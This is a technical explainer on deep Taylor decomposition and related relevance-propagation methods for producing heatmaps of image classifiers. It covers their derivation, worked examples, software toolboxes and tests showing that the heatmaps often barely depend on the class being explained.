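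| z+ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1, 0 |
| zB | (2, −1) | (4/3, 4/3) | 0.75 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Every row is a Taylor expansion with no remainder, and its entries add up to 1. Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

The second input lowers the score, which would be 2 if that input were 0. Yet the w²-rule gives it half of the relevance and the zB-rule a third. Its value of 1 is below its value at the root, which is 1.5 for the w²-rule and 4/3 for the zB-rule, and this negative difference times its negative weight is positive. Positive relevance under these two rules therefore means that an input's value is more favourable to the score than its value at the root, not that the input raised the score.

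This is sometimes desirable. In the three-pixel detector for the digit 0, the black pixel in the hole had a weight of −3 and received none of the score, although its blackness is arguably evidence for a 0. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the zB-rule divides the score of 1.5 into 0.6 for the stroke, 0.9 for the hole and nothing for the stray white dot, which already has the value that lowers the score most.

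But the credit depends on the range, even when the neuron and its inputs stay the same. If the second input in the table could go up to 10 instead of 2, the zB-rule would give it 82% of the relevance, even though this input lowers the score. If it could go only up to 1, the zB-rule would give it no relevance, just like the z+-rule.

The range of the inputs doesn't determine the rule either. The nearest root in the table, (1.5, 1.5), is a possible pair of ReLU activations, but the z+-rule uses one that is farther away. The advantage of the z+-rule is that its root is always within the range and has a simple formula. The z-rule's root is also within the range for ReLU activations, but the z-rule produces a very different explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the input range isn't a sufficient criterion for choosing a root.

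Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that the direction should instead come from a model of signal and noise in the data. In the distractor example of the previous section, which has the same weights, the signal was in the first input and the distractor in both. Removing only the signal means moving in the direction (1, 0), and the general rule then gives all the relevance to the first input. If the signal instead lowers the second input, the direction is (0, −1) and all the relevance goes to the second. Both answers are correct because the root in each case is the same input without its signal, much like the photograph without its building. This criterion is difficult to apply because someone has to know what the signal is or learn it from data.

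### Testing the rules on pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested their rules on a network of this form. Its inputs were the 28 × 56 pairs of handwritten MNIST digits from the first section, with the higher digit as a distractor. The network had 400 hidden neurons and the single output described in the previous section, and the researchers kept its biases at zero or below throughout the 300,000 training steps. The target was 100 for every positive example and 0 for the others, so the positive examples tended to receive about the same total relevance.

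In all four methods compared, most of the relevance fell on the digit that the network was supposed to detect. The z+-rule was not included because it needs inputs that are never negative, and black pixels had a value of −0.5. The zB-rule used bounds of −0.5 and 1.5.

| Method | Relevance adds up to the score | Negative relevance | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | No | None | Unbalanced and incomplete, with much relevance at the empty border |
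| Whole-network expansion at the nearest root | No, a large part is missing | Little or none | Selective but not quite complete |
| w²-rule | Yes | None | Blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digit |
| zB-rule | Yes | None | Blurred, but complete and well aligned |

The loss in the whole-network expansion is striking for a network with only one hidden layer. Less than a tenth of the original score was left at the root when the search stopped, so the rest of the loss must come from the Taylor remainder, which arises because neurons switch on or off between the root and the image.

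The w²-rule divides each hidden neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every picture, so its heatmap is a weighted sum of 400 fixed patterns. This is probably why the heatmap aligns poorly. The zB-rule also takes the pixel values into account.

The two rules were proven to satisfy conservation and positivity, so their perfect results on both mainly confirm that the code worked. The differences in appearance are more informative, but the researchers judged them by eye. Even sensitivity analysis mostly found the right digit, so the task was probably too easy to distinguish good explanations from mediocre ones.

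In a supplement, Montavon and colleagues also compared their heatmaps with those of the earlier LRP rules. With α = 2 and β = 1, LRP produced a large amount of negative relevance on the digit pictures. Other settings left some relevance on the distractor or gave negative relevance to black areas. The pixel coding may partly explain the result for black areas, since a black pixel is coded as −0.5 and so contributes negatively when its weight is positive, even though nothing is there. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same across networks and datasets, whereas the best LRP settings varied. But LRP's heatmaps were sharper and tended to give very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for this advantage to future work.

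## Extending the rules to a deep network

Montavon and colleagues derived their rules for a network with one hidden layer. There, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is a known function of the inputs and so is easy to expand. In a deeper network, the relevance of a neuron in a middle layer also depends on the layers above it.

Suppose a network that recognises cats has two neurons that detect horizontal edges in different parts of the picture. One responds to the cat's whiskers and the other to a window blind. They may be equally active, but only the whiskers are a sign of a cat, and that distinction is made in the higher layers. A formula for a neuron's relevance would therefore have to include the whole forward pass above the neuron and the whole backward pass down to it. Samek and colleagues call this function "typically very complex" in their review of explanation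 methods.

Montavon and colleagues replace it with a relevance model, a simple function that estimates a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. They give the model the same form as their network with one hidden layer so that the rules they have already derived apply to it. The model has two versions, only one of which needs training.

### A model trained to predict relevance

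Both versions assume that the network alternates between ReLU neurons, indexed by j, and pooling neurons, indexed by k, each of which combines a group of ReLU neurons. The index l stands for the ReLU neurons in the next layer up. The trained version, called the min-max model, estimates the relevance of pooling neuron k as follows:

y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j)

a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l v_lj + d_j)

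R̂_k = Σ_j y_j

The units y_j are part of the relevance model, not the network, and training sets v_ij, v_lj and d_j. Each unit responds to a pattern in the activations x_i. Its bias a_j depends on the relevances R_l in the layer above and is never positive, so it can only inhibit the unit.

Suppose the activations contribute 3 to a unit, d_j is −5, and there is one neuron above, connected with a weight of 1. If that neuron has no relevance, the bias is −5 and the unit stays at zero. If its relevance is 4, the bias rises to −1 and the unit's value is 2. If its relevance is 10, the bias reaches its maximum of zero and the unit reaches its maximum of 3. In the cat example, a unit that responds to edges would stay at zero at the window blind, because no neuron above it has relevance there.

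Training minimises the average squared difference between the estimate R̂_k and the true relevance R_k, which comes from applying the z+-rule to the layer above. The backward pass then gives each unit the relevance R_j = y_j and divides it among the inputs by one of the usual rules, using the weights v_ij instead of the network's own.

Using a trained relevance model conserves relevance only as well as the model predicts it. If the model estimates a neuron's relevance as 9 when it is actually 10, the neuron's inputs receive a total of 9. Training the relevance model can also end in different solutions, so the heatmap isn't unique. Each input's share depends on the relevance model's weights v_ij, so a flaw in that model can look like a flaw in the network.

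### A model that needs no training

Large networks can take weeks or months to train, and Montavon and colleagues wanted to explain them without training a relevance model for every neuron. Their alternative starts from the relevance that a pooling neuron has received through the z+-rule:

R_k = Σ_l [x_k w_kl⁺ / Σ_k' x_k' w_k'l⁺] R_l

The activation x_k is a factor in every term, so it can be moved in front of the sum. It can also be written as the sum of the activations in its pool, Σ_j x_j, times a ratio. This gives

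R_k = (Σ_j x_j) · c_k · d_k

with

c_k = x_k / Σ_j x_j

d_k = Σ_l [w_kl⁺ R_l / Σ_k' x_k' w_k'l⁺]

The pooling ratio c_k is always 1 for sum pooling. For max pooling, it is the largest activation in the pool divided by the sum of all activations in the pool. The top-down term d_k is the relevance that neuron k receives per unit of its activation, and it carries the information from the higher layers.

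This is exact so far, but the method then approximates by treating c_k and d_k as constants when the activations x_j change. Montavon and colleagues argue that the pooling ratio stays the same if all the activations in a pool grow by the same factor or swap values, and that independent changes in a large pool are much like swaps. The top-down term depends on the neuron's own activation most directly through the sum in the term's denominator, where that activation is one of many. These arguments make the approximation plausible but don't prove it, and Sixt and Landgraf accept a constant factor at most within a single linear region.

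If C stands for the product c_k d_k, the relevance becomes

R_k = Σ_j max(0, Σ_i x_i (C w_ij) + C b_j)

This is the network with one hidden layer again, with all its weights and biases multiplied by the same positive number. The earlier derivation therefore applies. It first divides the relevance of the pooling neuron in proportion to the activations in its pool:

R_j = [x_j / Σ_j' x_j'] R_k

The z+-rule then divides R_j among the neurons below, as before. C multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels and its value isn't needed. The rule uses only the network's own weights.

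The z+-rule can now be repeated one layer further down, because its result has the right form. Moving x_i in front of the sum gives

R_i = x_i · Σ_j [w_ij⁺ R_j / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺]

which is again an activation times a positive factor. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues argue that this factor is also nearly constant, since the neuron's own activation affects it only through two nested sums. The same step then works for the next layer, and so on down to the first.

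The w²-rule and the zB-rule don't work in the middle of a network, because both can assign relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero. To pass relevance further down, the method needs it to equal the activation times a constant, which would be zero for such a neuron. This doesn't matter in the first layer, where relevance isn't passed any further. The zB-rule applies there if the pixel values are bounded, and the w²-rule if the inputs can be any real numbers.

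Other rules can use the same relevance model. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) write relevance as a ReLU activation times a factor and obtain several LRP rules by changing the root point. Samek and colleagues do the same for the γ-rule. The model makes it possible to go from one layer to the next but doesn't determine which rule to use.

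### The complete backward pass

For each layer, let x be the vector of its inputs, R the vector of relevances of its outputs, and W the weight matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each output. W⁺ is W with its negative weights set to zero. The symbols ⊙ and ⊘ mean multiplying and dividing two vectors entry by entry.

1. Run the network forward on the image and store the activations of every layer.
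2. Set the relevance of the output neuron for the chosen class to its score, and that of all other output neurons to zero.
3. Work backwards through the layers. At a pooling layer, divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their activations.
4. At each convolution or dense layer except the first, apply the z+-rule in four steps:
   - z = (W⁺)ᵀ x
   - s = R ⊘ z
   - c = W⁺ s
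   - new relevance = x ⊙ c
5. At the first layer, apply the zB-rule or the w²-rule.
6. If the image is in colour, add up the relevances of the three colour channels at each pixel.

In step 4, z contains the total positive contribution to each output, and s contains the relevance per unit of that contribution. Multiplying by W⁺ sends these amounts back along the positive connections, and multiplying by x scales the result by each input's activation. If an entry of z is zero, the corresponding entry of s is set to zero.

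The zB-rule also has a matrix form. With l and h for the vectors of lowest and highest pixel values, and W⁻ for the negative part of the weights, it is

s = R ⊘ (Wᵀ x − (W⁺)ᵀ l − (W⁻)ᵀ h)

new relevance = x ⊙ (W s) − l ⊙ (W⁺ s) − h ⊙ (W⁻ s)

For convolution layers, programmers don't have to write out these matrices. The tutorial's sample code copies the layer, sets its negative weights and its biases to zero, then uses the library's ordinary forward and backward functions for the two multiplications.

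The procedure is fast. Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for a method that covers one patch of the image at a time. They used a different mix of LRP rules, but deep Taylor decomposition uses the same loop and should take about as long.

### A two-layer example

Consider a picture with three pixels, which range from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pixels 1 and 2 are white and pixel 3 is black. The network has three hidden neurons, one output neuron and no biases:

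| Hidden neuron | Weights from pixels 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | −1, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | −1 |

The score is 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 6.

The z+-rule uses only the positive contributions to the output, 6 from A and 3 from B. In the four steps above, z is 9, s is 6/9 = 2/3, and c is (4/3, 2, 0). Multiplying c by the activations (3, 1, 3) gives relevances of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

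The zB-rule then divides the neurons' relevance among the pixels. For neuron A, the three numerators are 2, 1 and 1, so the rule splits its relevance of 4 into 2, 1 and 1. The black pixel gets a share because its weight is negative and it has the value that lowers A least. For neuron B, the numerators are 0, 2 and 0, so pixel 2 gets all of B's relevance. Neuron C has no relevance to divide.

| Layer | Relevances | Sum |
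|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden neurons A, B, C | 4, 2, 0 | 6 |
| Pixels 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |

The heatmap is easy to misread, even though the sums are correct. Pixel 1 has a third of the relevance, yet the score would still be 6 if that pixel were black. Making it black would lower A, which would reduce the score by 4 points, but it would also raise B and lower C, which together would add the 4 points back. The backward pass uses the positive connection through A and leaves out the negative ones that cancel its effect. Gradient × input includes all of them and gives the pixels 0, 6 and 0.

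Montavon and colleagues demonstrate a different weakness of gradient × input with a small network that returns the larger of two non-negative inputs. Its three hidden ReLU neurons compute the first input minus the second, the second minus the first, and the sum of the two inputs. The output is half the total of the three activations.

For the inputs (2.6, 2.4), gradient × input assigns 2.6 to the first input and 0 to the second. A small change in the inputs, to (2.4, 2.6), reverses this, with 0 assigned to the first and 2.6 to the second. With the z+-rule in both layers, the same change moves the relevances only from (1.4, 1.2) to (1.2, 1.4).

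The researchers saw the same behaviour in a convolutional network when they moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the picture. Only the deep Taylor relevances changed fairly smoothly. This is an advantage over methods that depend on a noisy gradient, although an explanation that spread the score evenly over all pixels would be just as smooth.

### The digit pairs with a deeper network

Montavon and colleagues tested both relevance models on the pairs of digits from the previous section, this time using a network with two layers of ReLU neurons, each followed by pooling. Pooling summed the outputs of the first layer's 400 neurons in groups of four to give 100 values, and summed the outputs of the second layer's 400 neurons to give the score. The backward pass used the z+-rule in the upper layer and the zB-rule in the lower one. They trained the min-max model alongside the network.

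In the journal version, they show heatmaps for 12 pictures:

| Method | Relevance adds up to the score | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | No | Unbalanced, with some relevance at the empty border or on the wrong digit |
| Whole-network expansion at the nearest root | No, much of it is missing | Clean background, but some relevance on the wrong digit |
| Deep Taylor, min-max model | Almost | More balanced, with less relevance on the wrong digit |
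| Deep Taylor, training-free model | Yes | Similar to the min-max model |

The extra layer made the task harder for the two older methods but hardly affected deep Taylor decomposition, whose heatmaps resembled those for the network with one hidden layer. Its heatmaps also spread relevance over more pixels than those of the other methods.

Since the two relevance models gave heatmaps of similar quality, Montavon and colleagues concluded that the approximations behind the training-free model also hold in practice. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The network pooled by adding, so the pooling ratio was exactly 1 and the experiment tested only the top-down term. The perfect conservation isn't evidence either, because the shares in each rule add up to 1 whether or not the top-down term is constant. The only remaining evidence is that the two sets of heatmaps looked alike, and both came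 from the same rules in the same layers.

### Photographs

The training-free model made it possible to explain networks of realistic size. Montavon and colleagues applied it to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, which other researchers had trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They used the zB-rule in the first convolution layer and the z+-rule in all higher convolution and dense layers, with special treatment for positive biases and normalisation layers. The test pictures came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons.

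The 2015 version of the paper shows eight of these pictures and a closer study of a ninth. The heatmaps marked the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat, the flame above some matchsticks and the wheels of a motorcycle. When a picture contained two frogs or two stupas, the heatmaps marked both. They mostly left out distracting patterns, such as the horizontal lines above the cat's head and the grass behind the motorcycle. Sensitivity analysis concentrated on a few pixels, marked one frog more strongly than the other and missed part of the shark's outline.

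The results were worse for two pictures, in which a significant amount of relevance ended up on the background. One showed overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, and the other a scooter in a busy street. Montavon and colleagues thought that such scenes confuse both the network and the heatmapping procedure. A heatmap alone can't show which of them is confused, since a network that really relies on the street should also produce a heatmap with relevance there.

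The same difficulty affects the comparison of the two networks. GoogleNet is more accurate, and its heatmaps were sharper and placed more relevance on the object, while CaffeNet's included more of the context. Even among the sheep, GoogleNet's heatmaps picked out a characteristic v-shaped nose. The researchers took this as a sign that more accurate predictions rest on more precise patterns. This fits the results but assumes that the heatmaps are faithful.

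The heatmap for the ninth picture, a volcano, follows the mountain's outline. Relevance falls on both sides of the edge, which makes sense because an edge detector needs pixels from both sides. Up close, the heatmap also shows a regular grid. CaffeNet's first kernels move across the image four pixels at a time and GoogleNet's move two, so neighbouring pixels fall under different numbers of kernel positions. The grid therefore probably reflects the layout of the first layer rather than evidence for a volcano.

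The only ImageNet evidence is the researchers' own visual reading of these few pictures. They did not measure how well the heatmaps identified the pixels behind a prediction. For a quantitative comparison, they refer to an earlier study of "relevance propagation methods similar to deep Taylor decomposition".

### Compared with the earlier LRP rules

The paper's supplement also visually compares deep Taylor decomposition with LRP on both ImageNet networks. The deep Taylor heatmaps were steadier, as they were for the digits. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but its heatmaps for GoogleNet were too sparse.

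It is convenient to have no settings to tune, especially since there is usually no correct heatmap to tune them against. Consistency across networks is harder to interpret, because heatmaps that look the same for different networks may come from a reliable method or from one that isn't very sensitive to what each network has learned.

The LRP heatmaps were sharper than the deep Taylor heatmaps and showed less of the grid caused by the first layer. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues suggest making diffuse deep Taylor heatmaps sparser by replacing the z+-rule in the hidden layers with the rule for α = 2 and β = 1, since a β above zero has this effect. However, this rule no longer guarantees that no relevance is negative. To reduce the grid, they suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in various directions, computing a heatmap for each copy, shifting the heatmaps back and averaging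 them. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

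## Explaining a trained network without changing it

The backward pass uses the network's layers and weights without changing them, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Nobody has to retrain the network or plan its training with explanations in mind. The min-max version does need training, but only for a separate relevance model. Montavon and colleagues could therefore use other researchers' trained CaffeNet and GoogleNet unchanged, and they point out that the same can be done with the winner of any benchmark.

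Deep Taylor decomposition requires access to the weights of every layer and the activations that the image produces in them, so it doesn't work on a model behind a web service that returns only probabilities. Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

### Methods that alter the design and methods that need only outputs

Some explanation methods put conditions on the network's design. Class activation mapping reads its heatmap off the last feature maps, and it works only if the network averages each of these maps to a single number and feeds the averages into one dense layer. If F_k(u, v) is the value of map k at position (u, v), and w_kc is the weight of that map for class c, then the score is proportional to

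Σ_(u,v) Σ_k w_kc F_k(u, v)

apart from the bias. The inner sum is the share of position (u, v), so the architecture itself supplies a decomposition. But VGG-16 has several dense layers after its last convolution. To use the method on it, one would have to replace those layers and train again. (Grad-CAM, a later variant, avoids this by taking its weights from gradients.) The heatmap is also only as fine as the last feature maps, which may have 14 × 14 positions or fewer.

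Another option is trained attention, where the network learns how strongly to rely on each region of the image, and these strengths can be displayed. Montavon and colleagues object that such models are usually much more complex to design and train.

One can also choose a model that people can read directly, such as a shallow decision tree or a linear model with few inputs. Rahman and colleagues warn that these models may predict less well, and that even a linear model is hard to follow when it has many inputs. They also discuss networks that learn to produce an explanation with each prediction. Training these may require correct explanations as well as correct labels, and someone still has to check the results.

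Occlusion works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. It covers one patch of the image at a time with grey and records how much the score changes. Each patch requires a forward pass. For a VGG-16 input, covering the pixels one by one takes 50,176 passes, while patches of 10 × 10 pixels take about 530. Singh and colleagues say that going pixel by pixel can take up to several hours per image. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) describes the choice as one between methods that work on any model but need a lot of computation and methods that are fast but require knowledge of the architecture.

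| Method | Change to the network | Access needed | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | Particular final layers | Last feature maps and final weights | One forward pass |
| Trained attention | Extra parts, trained with the rest | Attention strengths | One forward pass |
| Occlusion | None | Inputs and outputs | One forward pass per patch |
| Integrated gradients | None | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
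| Deep Taylor decomposition | None | All weights and activations | One forward and one backward pass |

A backward pass is faster than occlusion, but it infers each pixel's share of the score from rules, whereas occlusion measures an actual change in the score. Singh and colleagues note that the backward pass's results are less closely tied to how the output varies. However, a photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so occlusion can lower the score for that reason alone.

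Deep Taylor decomposition leaves the network's architecture unchanged, which is a reason to prefer it to class activation mapping. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input also leave the architecture unchanged, so this is not a reason to prefer deep Taylor decomposition to them.

### Why it matters in use

The main benefit is that the explanation describes the network actually in use. If a hospital used one network for predictions and another, easier to interpret, for explanations, the explanations would describe only the second network. The two networks could reach the same diagnosis using different parts of the scan. Deep Taylor decomposition computes the heatmap from the same weights that produced the diagnosis. The heatmap can also be computed much later, for instance after a mistake is discovered, if the weights and image were saved.

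Developers can also choose whichever architecture predicts best. This is especially useful when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. A common remedy is transfer learning, in which developers take a network already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and continue training on their own, much smaller collection. Deep Taylor decomposition can explain the resulting network like any other. A team that wanted a specially designed network would need to find one already trained on a large collection or do that training itself. Singh and colleagues report that most studies explaining medical image classifiers use ready-made methods that assign relevance to pixels, largely because they are easy to add.

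The drawback is that the explanation is a separate calculation, which can be wrong even when the network's prediction is right. A shallow decision tree doesn't have this problem, because following its branches both produces the prediction and explains it.

### What the backward pass does with awkward layers

The derivation covered ReLU neurons with biases of zero or less, plus pooling. Real networks contain other components, and the backward pass needs a convention for each. The simplest convention is to leave out the softmax.

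**Positive biases.** Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance. In the z+-rule, input i then gets the fraction

x_i w_ij⁺ / (Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺ + max(0, b_j))

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron, the bias is 2, and the relevance is 6. The inputs receive 3 and 1, and the bias receives 2. This rule also covers a neuron that is active without support from any input, because the bias then receives all the relevance. But relevance assigned to a bias never reaches a pixel, so the heatmap adds up to less than the score. The 2017 tutorial's sample code sets the biases to zero and divides all 6 between the inputs, giving them 4.5 and 1.5. This conserves relevance but attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs.

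Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations in a convenient range during training. After training, such a layer multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging each of these layers into a neighbouring one. CaffeNet and GoogleNet use an older type of normalisation layer, and Montavon and colleagues passed the relevance through it as if it weren't there.

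Merging a convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it gives a layer with weights s · w_ij and bias s · b_j + t, which computes the same output as the two layers. If s is positive, it cancels from the fractions in the z+-rule, so merging affects the relevances only through the bias. If s is negative, merging can move all the relevance from one input to another. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, inputs 1 and 3, and no bias has the sum −1, which a normalisation layer with s = −1 and t = 0 turns into 1. Bypassing the normalisation layer gives all the relevance to the first input, although this input lowers the result. With the merged weights, −2 and 1, the second input gets all the relevance.

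Merging normalisation into a convolution is harder in DenseNet, where a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) swap the ReLU and the normalisation by changing the ReLU's threshold, which puts the normalisation next to the convolution. For networks with dense layers, *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* advises against combining LRP with batch normalisation.

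Networks such as ResNet have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so the backward pass has to divide relevance between the two routes. Suppose the skip connection carries 4 and the other route −1, and the sum has a relevance of 3. Dividing in proportion gives 4 and −1, which violates the requirement that relevance not be negative. Counting only positive contributions gives all 3 to the skip connection and nothing to the layers it skips.

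**Other activations and products.** Some newer activation functions dip below zero, so the z+-rule no longer guarantees positivity. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, stays positive, but Sixt and Landgraf show that extending the derivation to such functions introduces derivatives of as high an order as the network has layers. EfficientNet multiplies feature maps by factors that it computes from the image. For these products, Pahde and colleagues assign all the relevance to the feature map.

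### Toolboxes in 2025 and 2026

Three toolboxes illustrate how much of this a user has to handle.

| Toolbox | Built on | Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate 2.1.2 | TensorFlow 2 and Keras | Ready-made, with a version for bounded inputs |
| Captum 0.8.0 | PyTorch | Not ready-made |
| Zennit 1.0.0 | PyTorch | The user combines the z+-rule and the zB-rule |

iNNvestigate, the toolbox by Alber and colleagues, is the easiest route to a deep Taylor heatmap. One command strips the softmax and another creates the analyser. The example on its project page then divides the heatmap by its largest value for display, so the numbers in the picture no longer add up to the score. The toolbox is showing its age, however. Users must switch off eager execution, TensorFlow 2's normal way of running code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the code as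 April 2025, though the project had not been archived by September.

Captum offers a wide range of explanation methods, but its LRP support is limited to the ε-rule, with no built-in way to assign different rules to different layers, according to Anders, Neumann and colleagues (*Software for dataset-wide XAI*, 2026). They aren't neutral, since they developed Zennit, a competitor. Since version 0.6.0, Captum's LRP also stops with an error if a network uses the same module twice, according to the release notes. PyTorch programmers often define one ReLU and call it in several places, so they may have to rewrite a network's code even though its architecture can stay the same.

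Zennit has a similar requirement, since every activation function must be its own PyTorch module. But it has the most complete support for awkward layers. Its "canonizers" merge batch normalisation into adjacent layers and turn the additions in a ResNet into explicit modules to which a rule can apply. They alter the model in place, but only temporarily. The outputs stay the same, but the backward pass runs through a slightly different network from the one the developers wrote.

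Zennit's ready-made rule combinations reflect a shift in practice. In their example, Anders and colleagues use one that applies the zB-rule to the first layer, as deep Taylor decomposition does, but the γ-rule to the other convolutions and the ε-rule to dense layers.

### The same function with a different heatmap

These conventions would matter less if the heatmap depended only on the function the network computes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made this a formal requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, an explanation method should give them the same explanations.

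The z+-rule doesn't meet this requirement. Consider a neuron that adds two non-negative inputs, x1 + x2. A second network computes the same sum in a roundabout way, with two hidden neurons:

h1 = 2 · x1 + x2

h2 = x1

output = h1 − h2

For the inputs (1, 1), both networks output 2. In the first, each input contributes 1 and receives 1. In the second, h1 is 3 and h2 is 1. Only h1 contributes positively to the output, so it gets the whole relevance of 2 and divides it between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1. The result is (4/3, 2/3). A larger detour distorts the shares further:

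| Network | Output at (1, 1) | z+-rule | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (2 · x1 + x2) − x1 | 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |
| (9 · x1 + x2) − 8 · x1 | 2 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 |

Gradient × input passes because the gradient belongs to the function. The chain rule gives the same slopes whichever intermediate steps one goes through.

An input can receive relevance even when it has no effect on the output. Let h1 = x1 + x2 + 8 · x3 and h2 = 8 · x3. The third input cancels out of h1 − h2, yet at (1, 1, 1) the z+-rule gives it 1.6 of the total relevance of 2. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to produce this effect in an image classifier whose output has no connection to certain regions of the image. An added layer brings in signals from those regions that cancel in the next layer. Every prediction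 stays the same, but nearly all the relevance moves to the regions that can't affect the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own example is a different pair of networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), f and g both output 1. The z-rule assigns (1.5, −0.5) in f and (2, −1) in g, whereas the z+-rule assigns (1, 0) in both. That a rule gives the same result for one pair of networks is therefore no evidence that it is invariant.

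Products cause the same difficulty in rules that divide relevance equally between two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives the example of three numbers whose product is 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the shares are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6.

These examples are artificial, but merging batch normalisation provides a real test because it rewrites a network without changing its outputs. Pahde and colleagues compared heatmaps before and after merging on ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. One of the methods they tested was excitation backprop, which is equivalent to the z+-rule. They measured the share of relevance inside the box around the object, and the average fall in the score as they blurred the image, starting with the most relevant regions. Higher values are better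 for both measures.

| Network | Relevance in the box, before → after | Fall in score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.15 → 0.31 |

How the network is written down matters a great deal for DenseNet-121 but hardly at all for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Someone who skipped the merging might wrongly conclude that DenseNet-121 relies heavily on the background. The researchers also tested the z+-rule with the zB-rule in the first layer, the combination that deep Taylor decomposition uses, on a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes. Merging raised the share of top-ranked pixels on the relevant objects from 54% to 63% for complex questions and left it at 70% for simple ones.

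Montavon and colleagues set out to characterise behaviour, and the two networks behave identically. This is a reply to the possible objection that an explanation ought to reflect the different internal steps by which the networks reach their answers. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may settle on either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending only on the random starting values.

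Rewriting networks in a standard form before explaining them removes some of these differences. Software can merge two successive layers that have no activation function between them, which would turn h1 − h2 back into x1 + x2. If h1 and h2 are ReLU neurons, the network still computes the same function for non-negative inputs, but the software would first have to establish that neither ReLU ever sets a negative value to zero.

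## Whether the heatmap depends on the class being explained

A deep Taylor heatmap can stay almost the same when the output it is supposed to explain changes completely. The method can also give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function, but this is less serious.

Given a photograph of a cat next to a dog, a classifier computes a score for each animal from the same activations, using different weights in its last layer. If a heatmap explains a score, the heatmaps for the two classes should differ. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second check in 2018, which replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers. The network then produces nonsense, so the heatmap should change. If it looks the same as before, it can't have depended on what the last layer had learned.

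Montavon and colleagues' digit experiments couldn't have shown whether the heatmap depends on the class being explained, because their networks had a single output and so there was no second class to compare.

### Three tests on three networks

In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested deep Taylor decomposition along with other methods that replace the ordinary gradient with a modified backward pass. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a small network with four convolution layers and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. All results come from 200 validation images.

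The first test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. Their similarity was measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The SSIM was very close to 1 for deep Taylor decomposition and between 0.4 and 0.8 for methods that passed. In one example, the z+-rule was used to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them was only 0.000371.

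In the second test, the researchers randomised the weights one layer after another, starting with the last, and compared each new heatmap with the original. The deep Taylor maps stayed nearly identical even after some of the convolution layers had lost their trained weights. Occasionally the whole map changed sign because the random weights made the score negative, and the z+-rule passes that sign down to every pixel. The researchers didn't count this as a real change, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.

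The third test kept the class and the weights unchanged. The researchers replaced the relevances at a chosen layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set down through the network. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they are proportional. In convolution layers, they compared the results separately at each position. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths through each network.

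For nearly all the modified methods, the two unrelated sets of relevances ended up with a similarity of at least 0.99. The clear exceptions were the DeepLIFT method and the z-rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+-rule was above 0.999999, so the two explanations were practically the same.

Guided backpropagation and the version of deep Taylor decomposition that learns the signal's direction from data also failed. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed all the tests.

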